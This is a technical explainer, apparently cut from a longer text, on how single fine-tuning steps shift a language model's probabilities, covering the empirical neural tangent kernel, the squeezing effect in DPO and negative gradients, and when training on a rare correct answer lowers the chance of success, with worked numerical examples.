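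Zhang and colleagues use symmetry to argue that training on text to which the model already assigns high probability should do less damage to its earlier knowledge. They reason that pretraining on that knowledge made such text more probable, so training on the text should also make the knowledge more probable. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because symmetry holds at one setting of the parameters and the text may have become probable because of different pretraining data.

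To first order, a step never lowers the total log-probability of the training completion, but it can lower the log-probability of individual tokens in it. A single token's log-probability changes by η times the inner product of that token's gradient with the sum of all the tokens' gradients. This inner product is the squared length of the token's own gradient, which raises the token's log-probability, plus its inner products with the other tokens' gradients, which can be negative and large enough to outweigh it.

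### Training only the output matrix

If only the last weight matrix is trainable, the kernel has a simple exact form. A language model turns each prefix into a list of numbers, the hidden state φ, and then computes each token's logit as the inner product of φ with that token's row of the output matrix. Suppose we train the output matrix and hold everything else fixed. (This assumes that the model doesn't reuse the output matrix to encode its input, as some do.)

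The logit of token i depends only on row i, and its gradient with respect to that row is φ. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) writes this out for a general language model. The gradients of two different tokens' logits involve different rows, so their inner product is zero. For the same token at two prefixes, it is the inner product of the two hidden states. Therefore

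K(o, u) = (φ(o) · φ(u)) × I

A push on one token's logit moves only that token's logit, scaled by the dot product of the two hidden states. At a shared prefix, this scale is φ · φ, the squared length of the hidden state. The identity kernel is then exact up to a positive factor that the learning rate can absorb. For example, if the hidden state is (2, 1), the scale is 5, and a step with η = 0.1 has the same effect there as a step with η = 0.5 under the identity kernel.

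The effect on another prefix depends on the inner product of the two hidden states, and so on the angle between them. Suppose we train on "all" after "So long and thanks for", which has hidden state (2, 1), and the other prefix has hidden state (1, 0). The inner product is 2, so with η = 0.1 each logit at the other prefix changes by 0.2 times the residual.

| Token | Residual at training prefix | Logit change at observed prefix | Probability there before the step | Change in log-probability |
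|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.56 | +0.112 | 0.10 | +0.137 |
| the | −0.33 | −0.066 | 0.30 | −0.041 |
| your | −0.15 | −0.030 | 0.50 | −0.005 |
| that | −0.08 | −0.016 | 0.10 | +0.009 |

The average logit change, weighted by the probabilities at the observed prefix, is −0.025. The logit of "that" falls by less than the average, so its log-probability rises. If the inner product were −2 and the probabilities the same, every change would have the opposite sign, so training on "all" at one prefix would make it less likely at the other. If the hidden states were at right angles, the logits at the observed prefix would not change.

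For two completions, the gradient inner product becomes

g_o · g_u = sum over m and l of (r(oₘ) · r(uₗ)) × (φ(oₘ) · φ(uₗ))

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) expands the output-layer gradient in this way, but averages over tokens instead of summing. A pair of positions contributes a lot only if their hidden states strongly align or oppose each other, and their residuals do too. The program can compute all these quantities without a backward pass.

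This case also shows how a token in the training completion can lose probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, a and b, and the training completion has a at the first position and b at the second. The hidden states at these positions have length 1 and an inner product of 0.9. The model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at the first position and 0.1 at the second. With η = 0.1, the log-probability of b at the second position rises by 0.146. Training on b also raises b's logit relative to a's at the first position, by more than training on a lowers it, so the log-probability of a there falls by 0.014. The log-probability of the whole completion still rises by 0.132.

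### What the other layers add

Ordinary fine-tuning usually trains the lower layers as well. The kernel is then a sum with one term for each group of parameters, because an inner product is a sum over parameters. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses this to compute a separate kernel for each layer.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits the kernel into just two parts. One is the output-matrix part above. The other comes from the lower layers, whose updates shift the hidden state at the observed prefix. The output matrix, W, then turns that shift into logit changes:

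K(o, u) = (φ(o) · φ(u)) × I + W H(o, u) Wᵀ

where H(o, u) contains the inner products between the gradients of the hidden state's entries at the two prefixes. The lower-layer part can link different tokens. As a simple case, let H be the identity matrix, so that this part becomes W Wᵀ. If the rows of W for "12" and "twelve" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their inner product is 0.8, and a push of 1 on the logit of "twelve" adds 0.8 to the logit of "12". If these are A and B in the running example, training on B might raise A as well, which the identity kernel rules out.

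In practice, the output-matrix part seems not to distinguish much between examples. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between hidden states from different prompts and responses, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The mean was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest values, 0.25 and 0.04, were still positive. The sign reversal is possible in theory but didn't occur in these samples.

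When the inner product is positive, the output-matrix part gives its largest boost to the training token at every observed prefix. This is because the training token has the only positive entry in the residual, a positive scale keeps that entry the largest, and centring subtracts the same number from every token's entry. Training on "all" would favour "all" even where the word makes no sense. Tomihari concludes that useful, context-dependent learning has to come from the lower-layer part. In a reinforcement learning experiment on Pythia-2.8B, training only the output matrix barely improved the reward, while training the whole model afterwards improved it substantially. This result fits the argument, but it covers only one model and one kind of training.

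A similar structure appears inside the network, where every weight matrix multiplies a vector of activity, just as the output matrix multiplies the hidden state. In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a broad class of networks including transformers, the immediate effect of an update depends on inner products of these activity vectors, multiplied by an identity matrix. Another operator describes how the changes then spread through the rest of the network. They checked this factorisation on Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters.

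The model's current activity therefore limits what a step can change. If a matrix's input at the observed prefix is at right angles to all its inputs during training, the update to that matrix has no direct effect at that prefix. Hazelden and colleagues call this restriction "self-referential bias". It also limits the number of independent directions in which a step can move the network's internal state, though propagation through other layers can change the result considerably. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) proves a related result, that the kernel from training through a single token position is low-dimensional.

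Measuring the whole kernel of a large model is impractical, so Ren and Sutherland estimate a lower bound on its size. They take one training step, measure how much the observed log-probabilities change, and divide by the sizes of the centring matrix and the residual. If a small residual causes a large change, the kernel must be large. A small change doesn't show that the kernel is small, because a large kernel may act in directions other than the residual's.

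Zhang and colleagues applied the same measure to Qwen2.5-VL models that were learning to solve jigsaw puzzles. They used the original model's responses on an older task, locating objects in images, as the observed examples. The lower bound was much larger when the training completions contained only the answer than when they also contained reasoning. Length may explain part of this difference, since averaging the loss over a long completion reduces each token's contribution to the update.

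A large kernel can help an older task as easily as harm it, depending on whether the gradients point in similar directions. On the 3-billion-parameter model, reasoning written by GPT-4o generally gave a smaller lower bound than reasoning from a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, but caused more forgetting.

### Related measures of influence

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the term "neural tangent kernel" and studies networks with infinitely wide layers. With suitable random starting parameters, the kernel approaches a fixed limit as the layers widen, and in that limit it stays constant throughout training. The three-factor formula uses the empirical kernel, which is computed for a finite network at its current parameters and can change after every step. Predicting the effect of one small step doesn't require assuming that the layers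 are wide or that the kernel stays constant.

Predictions over many steps depend on the kernel staying nearly constant. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a pretrained transformer also does so if the network is wide enough. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning as regression with a constant kernel and uses the kernel's properties to predict how well different fine-tuning choices work.

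TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), adds up one-step influences over a training run. Each time the run uses a training example, the gradient inner product gives the approximate effect on the observed example. In practice, TracIn approximates the total from a few saved copies of the model:

TracIn score = sum over saved copies k of ηₖ × (g_o · g_u at copy k)

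If the inner product is 2 at one copy and −1 at another, both with η = 0.1, the score is 0.1. This total doesn't show that the example helped at one stage of training and hurt at the other.

Influence functions address a different question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the fully trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight and training again reached its optimum. To first order, an extra weight of ε changes the observed log-probability by

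ε × g_oᵀ H⁻¹ g_u

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss (not the H in Tomihari's formula). Its inverse gives more weight to directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the optimum moves further along them.

Weighting the inner product by the inverse Hessian can reverse its sign. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the gradients for examples u and o are g_u = (1, 0.1) and g_o = (1, −0.2). The plain inner product is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so one training step on u helps o. The inverse Hessian multiplies the two terms by 0.1 and 10, giving 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so extra weight on u hurts o at the new optimum.

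Ren describes the one-step analysis as a local extension of Koh and Liang's framework and considers the two essentially identical under mild assumptions. The claim that they are essentially identical seems too strong in general. The two analyses agree up to scale if the loss curves equally in every direction, but otherwise one example can help another in the next step and still hurt it once training has reached its new optimum.

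## Which answers gain and which lose probability

An SFT step changes the logit of every answer, and some answers that the model wasn't trained on can gain probability. If the step raised only one answer's logit, the probabilities of all the others would shrink by the same factor.

### When only one logit moves

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, give the exact formula for the simple case. If the logit of token m changes by δ and all the other logits stay where they are, then for every other token j

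new p(j) = p(j) / (1 + p(m) × (e^δ − 1))

The denominator is the same for every token, so the probabilities of all the other tokens shrink by the same factor. In the running example (A at 0.60, B at 0.01, 39 wrong answers at 0.01 each), raising only B's logit by 1 divides every other probability by 1.017. A falls from 0.600 to 0.590, each wrong answer falls from 0.0100 to 0.0098, and B rises to 0.027. The result is the same if all the logits shift by the same amount and B's rises by an additional 1, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

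SFT doesn't satisfy this condition. For a step on B, the residual is +0.99 for B, −0.60 for A and −0.01 for each wrong answer. The downward push on A is therefore 60 times as strong as the push on any wrong answer.

### A formula for each answer

Under the identity kernel, where a push on one logit moves only that logit, each logit changes by η times its entry in the residual. Let y be the training answer and p_k the probability of answer k before the step. To first order, the softmax changes p_k by p_k times the difference between k's logit change and the average logit change, weighted by probability. That average is

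η × sum over i of p_i × (1 if i = y, otherwise 0, minus p_i) = η × (p_y − S)

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. S is also the chance that two independent samples from the model agree. It is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and close to 0 if it spreads its probability over many answers. Subtracting the average from k's own logit change gives

Δp_k ≈ η × p_k × (1 if k = y, otherwise 0, minus p_k − p_y + S)

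In the running example, S is 0.60² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.364. The table shows the result of a step on B, per unit of learning rate.

| Answer | Probability before | Push on its logit | Relative change | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.246 | −0.1476 |
| B (training answer) | 0.01 | +0.99 | +1.344 | +0.0134 |
| Each of the 39 wrong answers | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.344 | +0.0034 |

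Multiplying by a step's learning rate gives the first-order change for that step. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that A falls to 0.5852, B rises to 0.0113 and each wrong answer rises to 0.0103. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives 0.5851, 0.0114 and 0.0103, so the approximation is good at this step size.

The 39 wrong answers gain only 0.0034 each, but together they receive 0.134 of the 0.148 that A loses, or 91%. B receives the other 9%, so the step lowers J even though B is correct.

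For the training answer itself, the formula agrees with one that RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, derive for a reinforcement learning step on a sampled token. In the notation above, with their reward-based weight set to 1, their result is

Δp_y ≈ η × p_y × [(1 − p_y)² + sum of p_k² over all other answers]

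For B, the two terms in the brackets are 0.9801 and 0.3639, which add up to the same 1.344.

### Why a rare target helps its rivals

The wrong answers gain probability even though the step lowers their logits. Their logits fall by only 0.01, while the average logit, which depends mostly on A, falls by 0.354, so they rise by 0.344 relative to the average.

B gains 0.0134, of which 0.0034 comes from the fall of A, just as it does for each wrong answer. The other 0.0100 comes from being the training answer. This extra part equals B's current probability, so it is small when the target is rare. The step also lowers A's logit sharply, because the residual lowers each untrained answer's logit in proportion to the probability the model gives that answer. A step on a rare answer therefore takes a lot of probability from the leading answer and moves only a small share of it to the target.

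The formula gives a simple test for which rivals benefit. An untrained answer gains, to first order, if

p_k < S − p_y

and loses if its probability is above that threshold. In the running example the threshold is 0.354, far above the 0.01 of each wrong answer.

Even a fairly likely rival can gain probability. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the step trains on the last. S is 0.46, so the threshold is 0.36 and the answer at 0.3 is below it. Per unit of learning rate, the leading answer loses 0.144, the target gains 0.126 and the middle answer gains 0.018. Most of the probability the leading answer loses goes to the target in this case, because there are only two rivals and the target starts out ten times as likely as B did.

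A training step on another answer can never raise the leading answer's probability, at least under the identity kernel. The threshold S is an average of the probabilities, weighted by those same probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is the leading answer's.

For the same reason, a step on the leading answer lowers the probability of every other answer. S − p_y is then zero or negative, and no probability is below it. A step on A raises A's probability by 0.0984 per unit of learning rate and lowers that of each of the 40 other answers by 0.0025. These 40 probabilities all fall by the same percentage because they start equal. When the other answers start with unequal probabilities, the likelier ones fall by a larger percentage.

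Untrained answers also cannot gain probability when the distribution is flat. If 40 answers have a probability of 0.025 each, S is 0.025 and the threshold is zero, so every untrained answer loses probability. Untrained answers gain only when the model concentrates its probability on some answers and the target is not among the most likely ones.

Under the identity kernel, an SFT step of any size multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two untrained answers j and k by e^(−η(p_j − p_k)). This factor is less than 1 when j is the likelier answer, so the step always lowers j's probability relative to k's. For example, A starts out 60 times as likely as each wrong answer, and after a step on B with η = 0.1 it is 56.6 times as likely. Ren calls this tendency "positive gradients scatter".

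### Repeating the step

The wrong answers lose their gains if training continues on the same example. The next table shows the step on B repeated five times. The learning rate is 1, which is very large but keeps the table short, and the values come from the exact softmax instead of the first-order formula.

| Steps on B | A | B | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
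| 1 | 0.444 | 0.036 | 0.0133 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.106 | 0.0147 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.246 | 0.0137 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.426 | 0.0110 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.579 | 0.0084 |

The wrong answers gain probability for two steps and then lose it. At the start, A is likely and B is rare, so S − p_y is large. After two steps, S has fallen to 0.121 and the probability of B has risen to 0.106, so the threshold S − p_y is about 0.015, almost exactly the probability of a wrong answer. From then on, every other answer loses probability as B gains it.

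This rise and fall occurs without any similarity between the answers, since the 39 wrong answers are unrelated to B under the identity kernel. A curve that rises and then falls is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model has linked an answer to the training answer.

### Answers with several tokens

For longer answers, the formula applies separately at each prefix of the training completion. Suppose the training completion is "Charles Darwin". At the first position, the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8, "Darwin" 0.1 and "Alfred" 0.1. After "Charles", it gives "Darwin" 0.9 and "Robert" 0.1.

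At the first position, S is 0.66 and the log-probability of "Charles" rises by 0.06η. At the second, S is 0.82 and the log-probability of "Robert" falls by 0.18η. The log-probability of the answer "Charles Robert Darwin" therefore falls by 0.12η in total, because the answer matches the training completion at the first token but differs at the second. The one-word answer "Darwin" differs at the first token, and its log-probability falls by 0.24η.

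If an update at one prefix changed predictions only at that prefix, training on one answer would leave another answer's next-token probabilities unchanged after the point where the two answers diverge. Two long answers that differ in their first word would then affect each other only through the probability of that word, however similar their meaning. A real model shares its parameters across prefixes, so an update at one prefix can also change predictions at others. The kernel's entries for pairs of different prefixes measure this effect.

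### When the kernel links similar answers

Suppose the lower layers link A and B ("12" and "twelve"), so that the kernel passes on 0.8 of any push on either answer's logit to the other's. A step on B now raises A's logit by −0.60 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.192 per unit of learning rate.

The link could instead be with a wrong answer. In the last column of the table, the kernel links A to no other answer and links B, with the same strength, to C, one of the 39 wrong answers (for instance, "twenty").

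| Answer | Identity kernel | B linked to A | B linked to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | −0.1476 | +0.0454 | −0.1523 |
| B (correct, training answer) | +0.0134 | +0.0039 | +0.0133 |
| C (wrong) | +0.0034 | −0.0013 | +0.0113 |
| Each other wrong answer | +0.0034 | −0.0013 | +0.0034 |

When B is linked to A, both correct answers gain probability and all the wrong ones lose it. B gains less than before because the link works in both directions, so most of the strong downward push on A carries over to B. A still loses probability unless the link is fairly strong, at least about 0.61.

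When B is linked to C, the wrong answer's probability rises more than three times as fast as it does under the identity kernel. Two answers can have similar gradients even if only one of them is correct. Whether a step on one correct wording helps the others therefore depends on the model and can only be determined by measurement.

### Ren and Sutherland's experiments

Ren and Sutherland studied how supervised fine-tuning on one response changes the probabilities of other responses to the same prompt. They used two datasets of prompts with a preferred and a rejected response: Anthropic-HH, which contains conversations with an AI assistant, and UltraFeedback, which contains more varied instructions. They drew 5,000 random training examples from each dataset and fine-tuned models on the preferred responses. They used four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two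 sizes of Qwen1.5, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters.

An open-ended prompt has too many possible responses to list, so Ren and Sutherland tracked 14 types of response. For 500 of the training prompts, they recorded the log-probability of each type during training and averaged the results over the prompts. The types fall into three groups. Some are sensible replies to the prompt, such as rephrasings of the preferred response that keep its meaning or its format. Others are fluent but irrelevant, such as the answer to a different question. The rest are ungrammatical, such as the preferred response with its words in random order.

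Ren's thesis describes the main patterns, which were consistent across the models.

| Response, scored after a training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The training response | rose throughout |
| Rephrasings of the training response | rose at first, then fell |
| A preferred response from the test set | rose at first, then fell |
| The training response to a different prompt | kept rising, though more slowly than the prompt's own |
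| Ungrammatical text | fell steadily |

These curves cover several epochs, or full passes through the 5,000 examples, so they do not measure single steps. Between two points on a curve, the model has trained on thousands of other prompts, its residuals have changed, and its kernel may have changed too. The experiment can show whether the general pattern fits the theory, but it can't confirm the per-answer formula or its numbers.

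Ren explains the rise and fall in the rephrasings' probabilities by two opposing effects. Training on a response pushes up the probability of similar responses, while the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 pushes down the probability of all other responses, including the rephrasings. As the model learns the training response, the residual shrinks and the upward push weakens, until the downward push outweighs it.

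This explanation seems incomplete, because a smaller residual slows the changes without reversing them. The entries of the residual always sum to zero, so the upward and downward pushes at a training prefix shrink together. In the repeated steps on B, the reversal happened because B had become likely. Something similar could happen in a language model as the wording of the training response comes to dominate the predictions. The pushes from thousands of other examples could also contribute. The averaged curves don't separate these causes.

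Some of the ungrammatical responses reuse the words of the training response. The scrambled version's probability fell steadily, which suggests that the update's effect depends on context. If training had made those words more likely everywhere, the scrambled version should have become more likely too. Its fall also shows that the update affects prefixes far from the training data, since after the first few words a scrambled response no longer resembles any training prefix. If the update had acted only at identical prefixes, as with an identity kernel, the rest of the scrambled text would have kept its probability.

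Ren also compared two kinds of fluent, irrelevant text: preferred responses from the test set, and random English sentences written by ChatGPT. The random sentences tended to start losing probability earlier. Ren attributes this to the test-set responses being more similar to the training responses, since both are helpful replies with a similar tone. This explanation is plausible, but the similarity is a judgement about the texts, not a direct measurement of the kernel.

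### Answers to the wrong question

The most surprising result is that the model becomes steadily more likely to respond to one training question with the answer to another. Suppose one training example pairs question 1 with response 1, and another pairs question 2 with response 2. As training continues, response 2 becomes more likely after question 1, although it doesn't answer that question.

The test-set responses are also preferred responses to other prompts, and they have the same general style. The main difference is that the model never trains on them, and their probability eventually falls. A general preference for the dataset's style therefore can't fully explain why the responses to other training questions keep rising in probability. Ren's explanation is that two effects raise the probability of response 2 after question 1. One comes from its similarity to response 1, and the other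 from training on response 2 after its own question. The second effect should be stronger when the two questions are similar.

Ren and Sutherland offer this as a possible explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a model uses a phrase or fact from the answer to one question when it answers another. Ren gives the example of a model that is asked for Python code to calculate a statistic called the F1 score and imports a function called "fscore" from a well-known library that has no function of that name. The name may come from forum posts or tutorials that used it as an informal abbreviation for the F1 score.

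Ren and Sutherland call the explanation "hypothetical", and the evidence for it is indirect. The curves plot the log-probability of a complete, fixed response, which can rise a lot while the response remains very unlikely. If the log-probability of a long response rises from −400 to −300, the response becomes e^100 times as likely, but the model would still practically never write it. Connecting the curves to hallucination would require showing that the rise carries over to short phrases or facts and that these appear more often in the model's own answers.

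### The squeezing effect

Some training methods also take steps that make bad answers less likely. The simplest such step is an SFT step with its sign reversed, which researchers call a negative gradient. To first order, this reverses the sign of every change in the running example. A step against B lowers B's probability by 0.0134 per unit of learning rate, lowers each wrong answer's by 0.0034 and raises A's by 0.1476.

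A gains 11 times as much probability as B loses, and the rest of A's gain comes from the 39 wrong answers, which the step didn't target. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect", in which a negative gradient on an unlikely answer moves probability from nearly all the other answers to the one that was already most likely.

This happens because the residual, with its sign reversed, lowers the targeted answer's logit by 1 − p_y and raises every other answer's logit in proportion to its own probability. A's logit rises by 0.60 and each wrong answer's by only 0.01. The most likely untargeted answer always gets the largest increase, so it gains relative to every other answer and its probability must rise. Only the targeted answer's logit falls, so its probability must fall. Both results hold for any learning rate under the identity kernel, and Ren lists them as guarantees. Whether the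 remaining answers gain or lose probability depends on the starting probabilities.

The squeezing effect occurs only if the step also changes logits other than B's. If a step lowered only B's logit, the formula at the start of this section would apply with a negative δ, and the probabilities of all the other answers would grow by the same factor. Huo and colleagues present this one-logit case as a proof of squeezing, but they make a sign error and conclude that the other probabilities fall. Their formula actually makes those probabilities all grow by the same factor, which does not happen under squeezing.

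Squeezing is strongest when the model strongly favours one answer and the step targets an answer that is already unlikely. A negative step on A, the leading answer, instead flattens the distribution, lowering A's probability by 0.0984 per unit of learning rate and raising that of each of the other 40 answers by 0.0025. RRV and colleagues prove that when a model divides most of its probability among a few strong options, a negative step on one of them sends most of the lost probability to the others. With four tokens at 0.25 each, a negative step on one lowers its probability by 0.1875 per unit of learning rate and raises that of each of the others by 0.0625.

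*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces Ren and Sutherland's demonstrations without a neural network, using only a softmax and a set of logits. The cases include positive steps, negative steps on flat distributions, and negative steps on likely and unlikely answers. Severe squeezing appears when a negative step targets an unlikely answer, and the paper proposes reducing the learning rate for such answers.

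### Squeezing in preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that includes negative gradients. Each training example contains a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. Each step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, and the steps shrink as the model learns to separate the two. Researchers had noticed that long DPO training often makes even the preferred response less likely.

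Ren attributes this to squeezing. In one experiment, a model had ten epochs of SFT and then DPO. During DPO, the log-probabilities of most tracked responses fell much faster than under continued SFT at the same learning rate. Ungrammatical responses, which resemble neither the preferred nor the rejected ones, fell especially fast.

To find out where the probability went, Ren looked at the model's most likely token after each prefix of the preferred response. The combined log-probability of these top tokens rose during DPO, and the same happened with the prefixes of a random response. The next-token distributions therefore became more peaked, as expected from squeezing. The top tokens needn't form a readable sentence, because each is predicted from the preferred response's earlier tokens, not from the previous top tokens.

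*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that process both images and text. It links squeezing to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers whose loss is already small. According to the paper, DPO often doesn't reduce the step enough for these answers, so they still contribute large, noisy gradients.

Unlike a single negative step, DPO pairs each negative push with a positive one. If the two pushes act at the same prefix with equal strength, the model's probabilities cancel out of the combined residual. When such a step raises B and lowers one wrong answer, only those two logits move. B's probability rises by 0.01 per unit of learning rate, the wrong answer's falls by 0.01, and A's doesn't change to first order, so there is no squeezing.

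Ren acknowledges this cancellation but argues that it mostly doesn't happen in practice, because a preferred and a rejected response usually diverge after a few tokens. From then on, the positive and negative pushes act at different prefixes. To test the idea, Ren trained a small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens on random sequences. Its predictions became flatter with positive steps alone and more peaked with positive and negative steps together.

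The training tokens in that test came from a uniform distribution, so any method that learned the data well would have made the predictions flatter. The flattening is therefore weaker evidence of incomplete cancellation than the peaks in the paired version.

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of answers that receive a low reward, and Huo and colleagues argue that squeezing limits the variety of solutions a model explores. As a check, they measured the average log-probability of the greedy answers to the 2024 AIME problems. It rose from −124.3 to −122.4 after training with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. This is consistent with squeezing, but rewarding correct answers that were already likely would have the same effect.

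### Why ordinary SFT doesn't squeeze

Ordinary SFT has only positive steps, so the residual always pushes the training answer up and the others down. If the training answer is rare, the residual pushes the leading answer down the most, which is the opposite of squeezing. If the training answer already leads, SFT makes the distribution more peaked, but the probability goes to the answer in the dataset rather than to some other likely answer.

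This argument applies to the prefix the model is trained on. At other prefixes, negative entries in the kernel could make a step that raises the training token's probability act like a negative gradient. Tomihari's measurements of hidden states make this unlikely for the output matrix, but they don't rule it out for the lower layers.

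## When training on a correct answer lowers the chance of success

When an SFT step trains on a rare answer, the most likely answer loses the most probability. If both answers are correct, the step can lower the success probability J. A short derivation gives the exact condition for completions of any length.

### The formula

J is the sum of the probabilities of all correct completions. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

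∇J = sum over correct completions c of π(c | x) × g_c = J × g⁺

Here g_c is the gradient of the log-probability of completion c, and g⁺ is its average over the correct completions that the model itself samples. Let g⁻ be the same average for the incorrect ones. The probabilities of all completions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero:

J × g⁺ + (1 − J) × g⁻ = 0

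Now split J × g⁺ into (1 − J) × J × g⁺ and J × J × g⁺. In the second part, the equation above lets us replace J × g⁺ with −(1 − J) × g⁻. This gives

∇J = J(1 − J) × (g⁺ − g⁻)

The training step adds η × g_u to the parameters, where g_u is the gradient for the training completion. To first order, therefore,

ΔJ ≈ η × J(1 − J) × [g_u · (g⁺ − g⁻)]

An SFT step raises J if its gradient, g_u, points more towards the model's own correct completions than towards its incorrect ones. The correctness of the training completion matters only through g_u, and training on a correct completion can lower J if g_u points more towards the incorrect ones.

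The derivation has five premises:

- The step is plain gradient descent on the summed loss, with η small enough to ignore higher-order terms.
- J is the chance of success when sampling from the unmodified probabilities. Greedy decoding or a lower temperature would need a different formula.
- The rule for marking a completion correct stays the same during the step.
- Every completion ends, so that the probabilities sum to 1. A maximum length ensures this if a cut-off text counts as a completion.
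- J is strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise there would be no correct or no incorrect completions to average over.

None of these involves the kernel, which can link any answers in any way. The training example can also come from a different prompt, as long as g⁺ and g⁻ belong to the prompt on which we measure J.

### The running example

Under the identity kernel, each gradient is a residual over the 41 answers. Subtracting g⁻ from g⁺ cancels the model's probabilities and leaves the distribution of the model's correct answers (A 98.4% of the time, B 1.6%) minus the distribution of its incorrect ones (2.6% each).

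For a step on B, the inner product of this difference with the residual is

0.99 × 0.0164 − 0.60 × 0.9836 + 39 × 0.01 × 0.0256 ≈ −0.564

Multiplying by J(1 − J), which is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238, gives −0.134.

| Training answer | Inner product | Change in J per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct, likely) | +0.403 | +0.096 |
| B (correct, rare) | −0.564 | −0.134 |
| One of the wrong answers | −0.606 | −0.144 |

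Training on B lowers J almost as much as training on a wrong answer does. With η = 0.1, one step on B lowers J from 0.61 to 0.5966, and the exact softmax gives the same value to four decimal places.

The drop in J depends on the model already favouring another correct answer. Suppose A were wrong and the 40 other answers were all correct. The same step on B would then raise J by 0.148 per unit of learning rate, because all the probability A lost would go to correct answers. If the model instead spread its probability evenly over 61 correct and 39 wrong answers, at 0.01 each, a step on any correct answer would raise J by only 0.004 per unit. So the predicted drop applies mainly to questions that the model already tends to get right with a different answer from the one it is trained on.

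### If the kernel links correct answers

An obvious objection is that a real kernel may link the two correct answers. If it passes on a fraction c of any push between A and B, the change in J from a step on B becomes

−0.134 + 0.229c

per unit of learning rate. The sign flips near c = 0.585. With the link of 0.8 used earlier, J rises by 0.049. The objection is therefore right in principle, but the link has to be strong.

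The link between A and B must be even stronger if the kernel links correct answers to wrong ones, which it probably does because they all answer the same question. Suppose every pair of answers has a link of at least b. The entries of the residual sum to zero, so a link shared by all pairs shrinks every relative change by the factor 1 − b but can't reverse any of them. A reversal has to come from the part of the link between A and B that exceeds b. The total link between A and B must therefore exceed 0.585 + 0.415b, which is about 0.79 if b is 0.5.

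Training on a correct answer therefore helps when correct answers resemble each other more than they resemble wrong ones, as measured by the model's gradients. In principle this is easy to check for a given training completion. One can sample completions from the model, average the gradients of the correct and incorrect ones separately, and compare the two averages' inner products with g_u.

### Training on the model's own correct answers

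Suppose we sample completions from the model, discard the incorrect ones and train on one of the rest. The average gradient of such a completion is g⁺ by definition. Since ∇J = J × g⁺, the expected change is

expected ΔJ ≈ η × J × (g⁺ · g⁺)

To first order, SFT on the model's own correct samples never lowers the expected J on that prompt, whatever the kernel, because g⁺ · g⁺ can't be negative. The expected step is gradient ascent on log J, since g⁺ is the gradient of log J.

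In the running example, training on A raises J by 0.096 per unit of learning rate, while training on B lowers it by 0.134. Because 98.4% of the correct samples are A and 1.6% are B, the average change is +0.092.

Without the filter, the average gradient is J × g⁺ + (1 − J) × g⁻, which is zero. In the example, 0.60 × 0.0959 − 0.01 × 0.1342 − 0.39 × 0.1442 is zero up to rounding. Training on unfiltered samples therefore leaves J unchanged in expectation, to first order, so all of the expected improvement with the filter comes from knowing which samples are correct.

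This guarantee covers only the average over samples for one prompt, so a single sample such as B can still lower J, and other prompts aren't covered. The guarantee is also easy to lose. Averaging the loss over tokens gives short completions more weight, so the average gradient is no longer g⁺. Sampling at a low temperature or keeping only the solutions that a reward model scores highest also changes the weights. Samples from an earlier copy of the model become more off-policy as training goes on.

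### Rebound and driving forces

Huang and colleagues rearrange the formula to separate the influence of the dataset from that of the model. The one-hot vector in the residual gives what they call the "driving force", and the subtracted probabilities give the "rebound force". For a one-token answer y and the identity kernel,

ΔJ ≈ η × J(1 − J) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = π⁺(y) − π⁻(y)

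rebound force = −J × (sum of π⁺(i)²) + (1 − J) × (sum of π⁻(i)²)

As before, π⁺ and π⁻ are the model's distributions over its correct and incorrect answers. Each sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. Here it is 0.968 for π⁺ and 0.026 for π⁻.

In the running example, the rebound force is −0.580 whichever answer we train on. A step on A has a driving force of 0.984, which is more than enough to overcome it. Because B makes up so little of the model's correct answers, a step on B has a driving force of only 0.016, which is too small to overcome the rebound force.

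The sign of the rebound force depends on the model's current state. It is negative when the model is usually right and its correct answers are nearly all alike. It is positive when the model is usually wrong in one particular way. In that case, even training on a different wrong answer can raise J. When the training answers are the model's own unfiltered samples, the average driving force exactly cancels the rebound force.

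For longer completions, Huang and colleagues sum both forces over pairs of positions, weighted by the kernel. To apply the result over many steps, they assume that the kernel's relative pattern stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

### Training a behaviour in and out again

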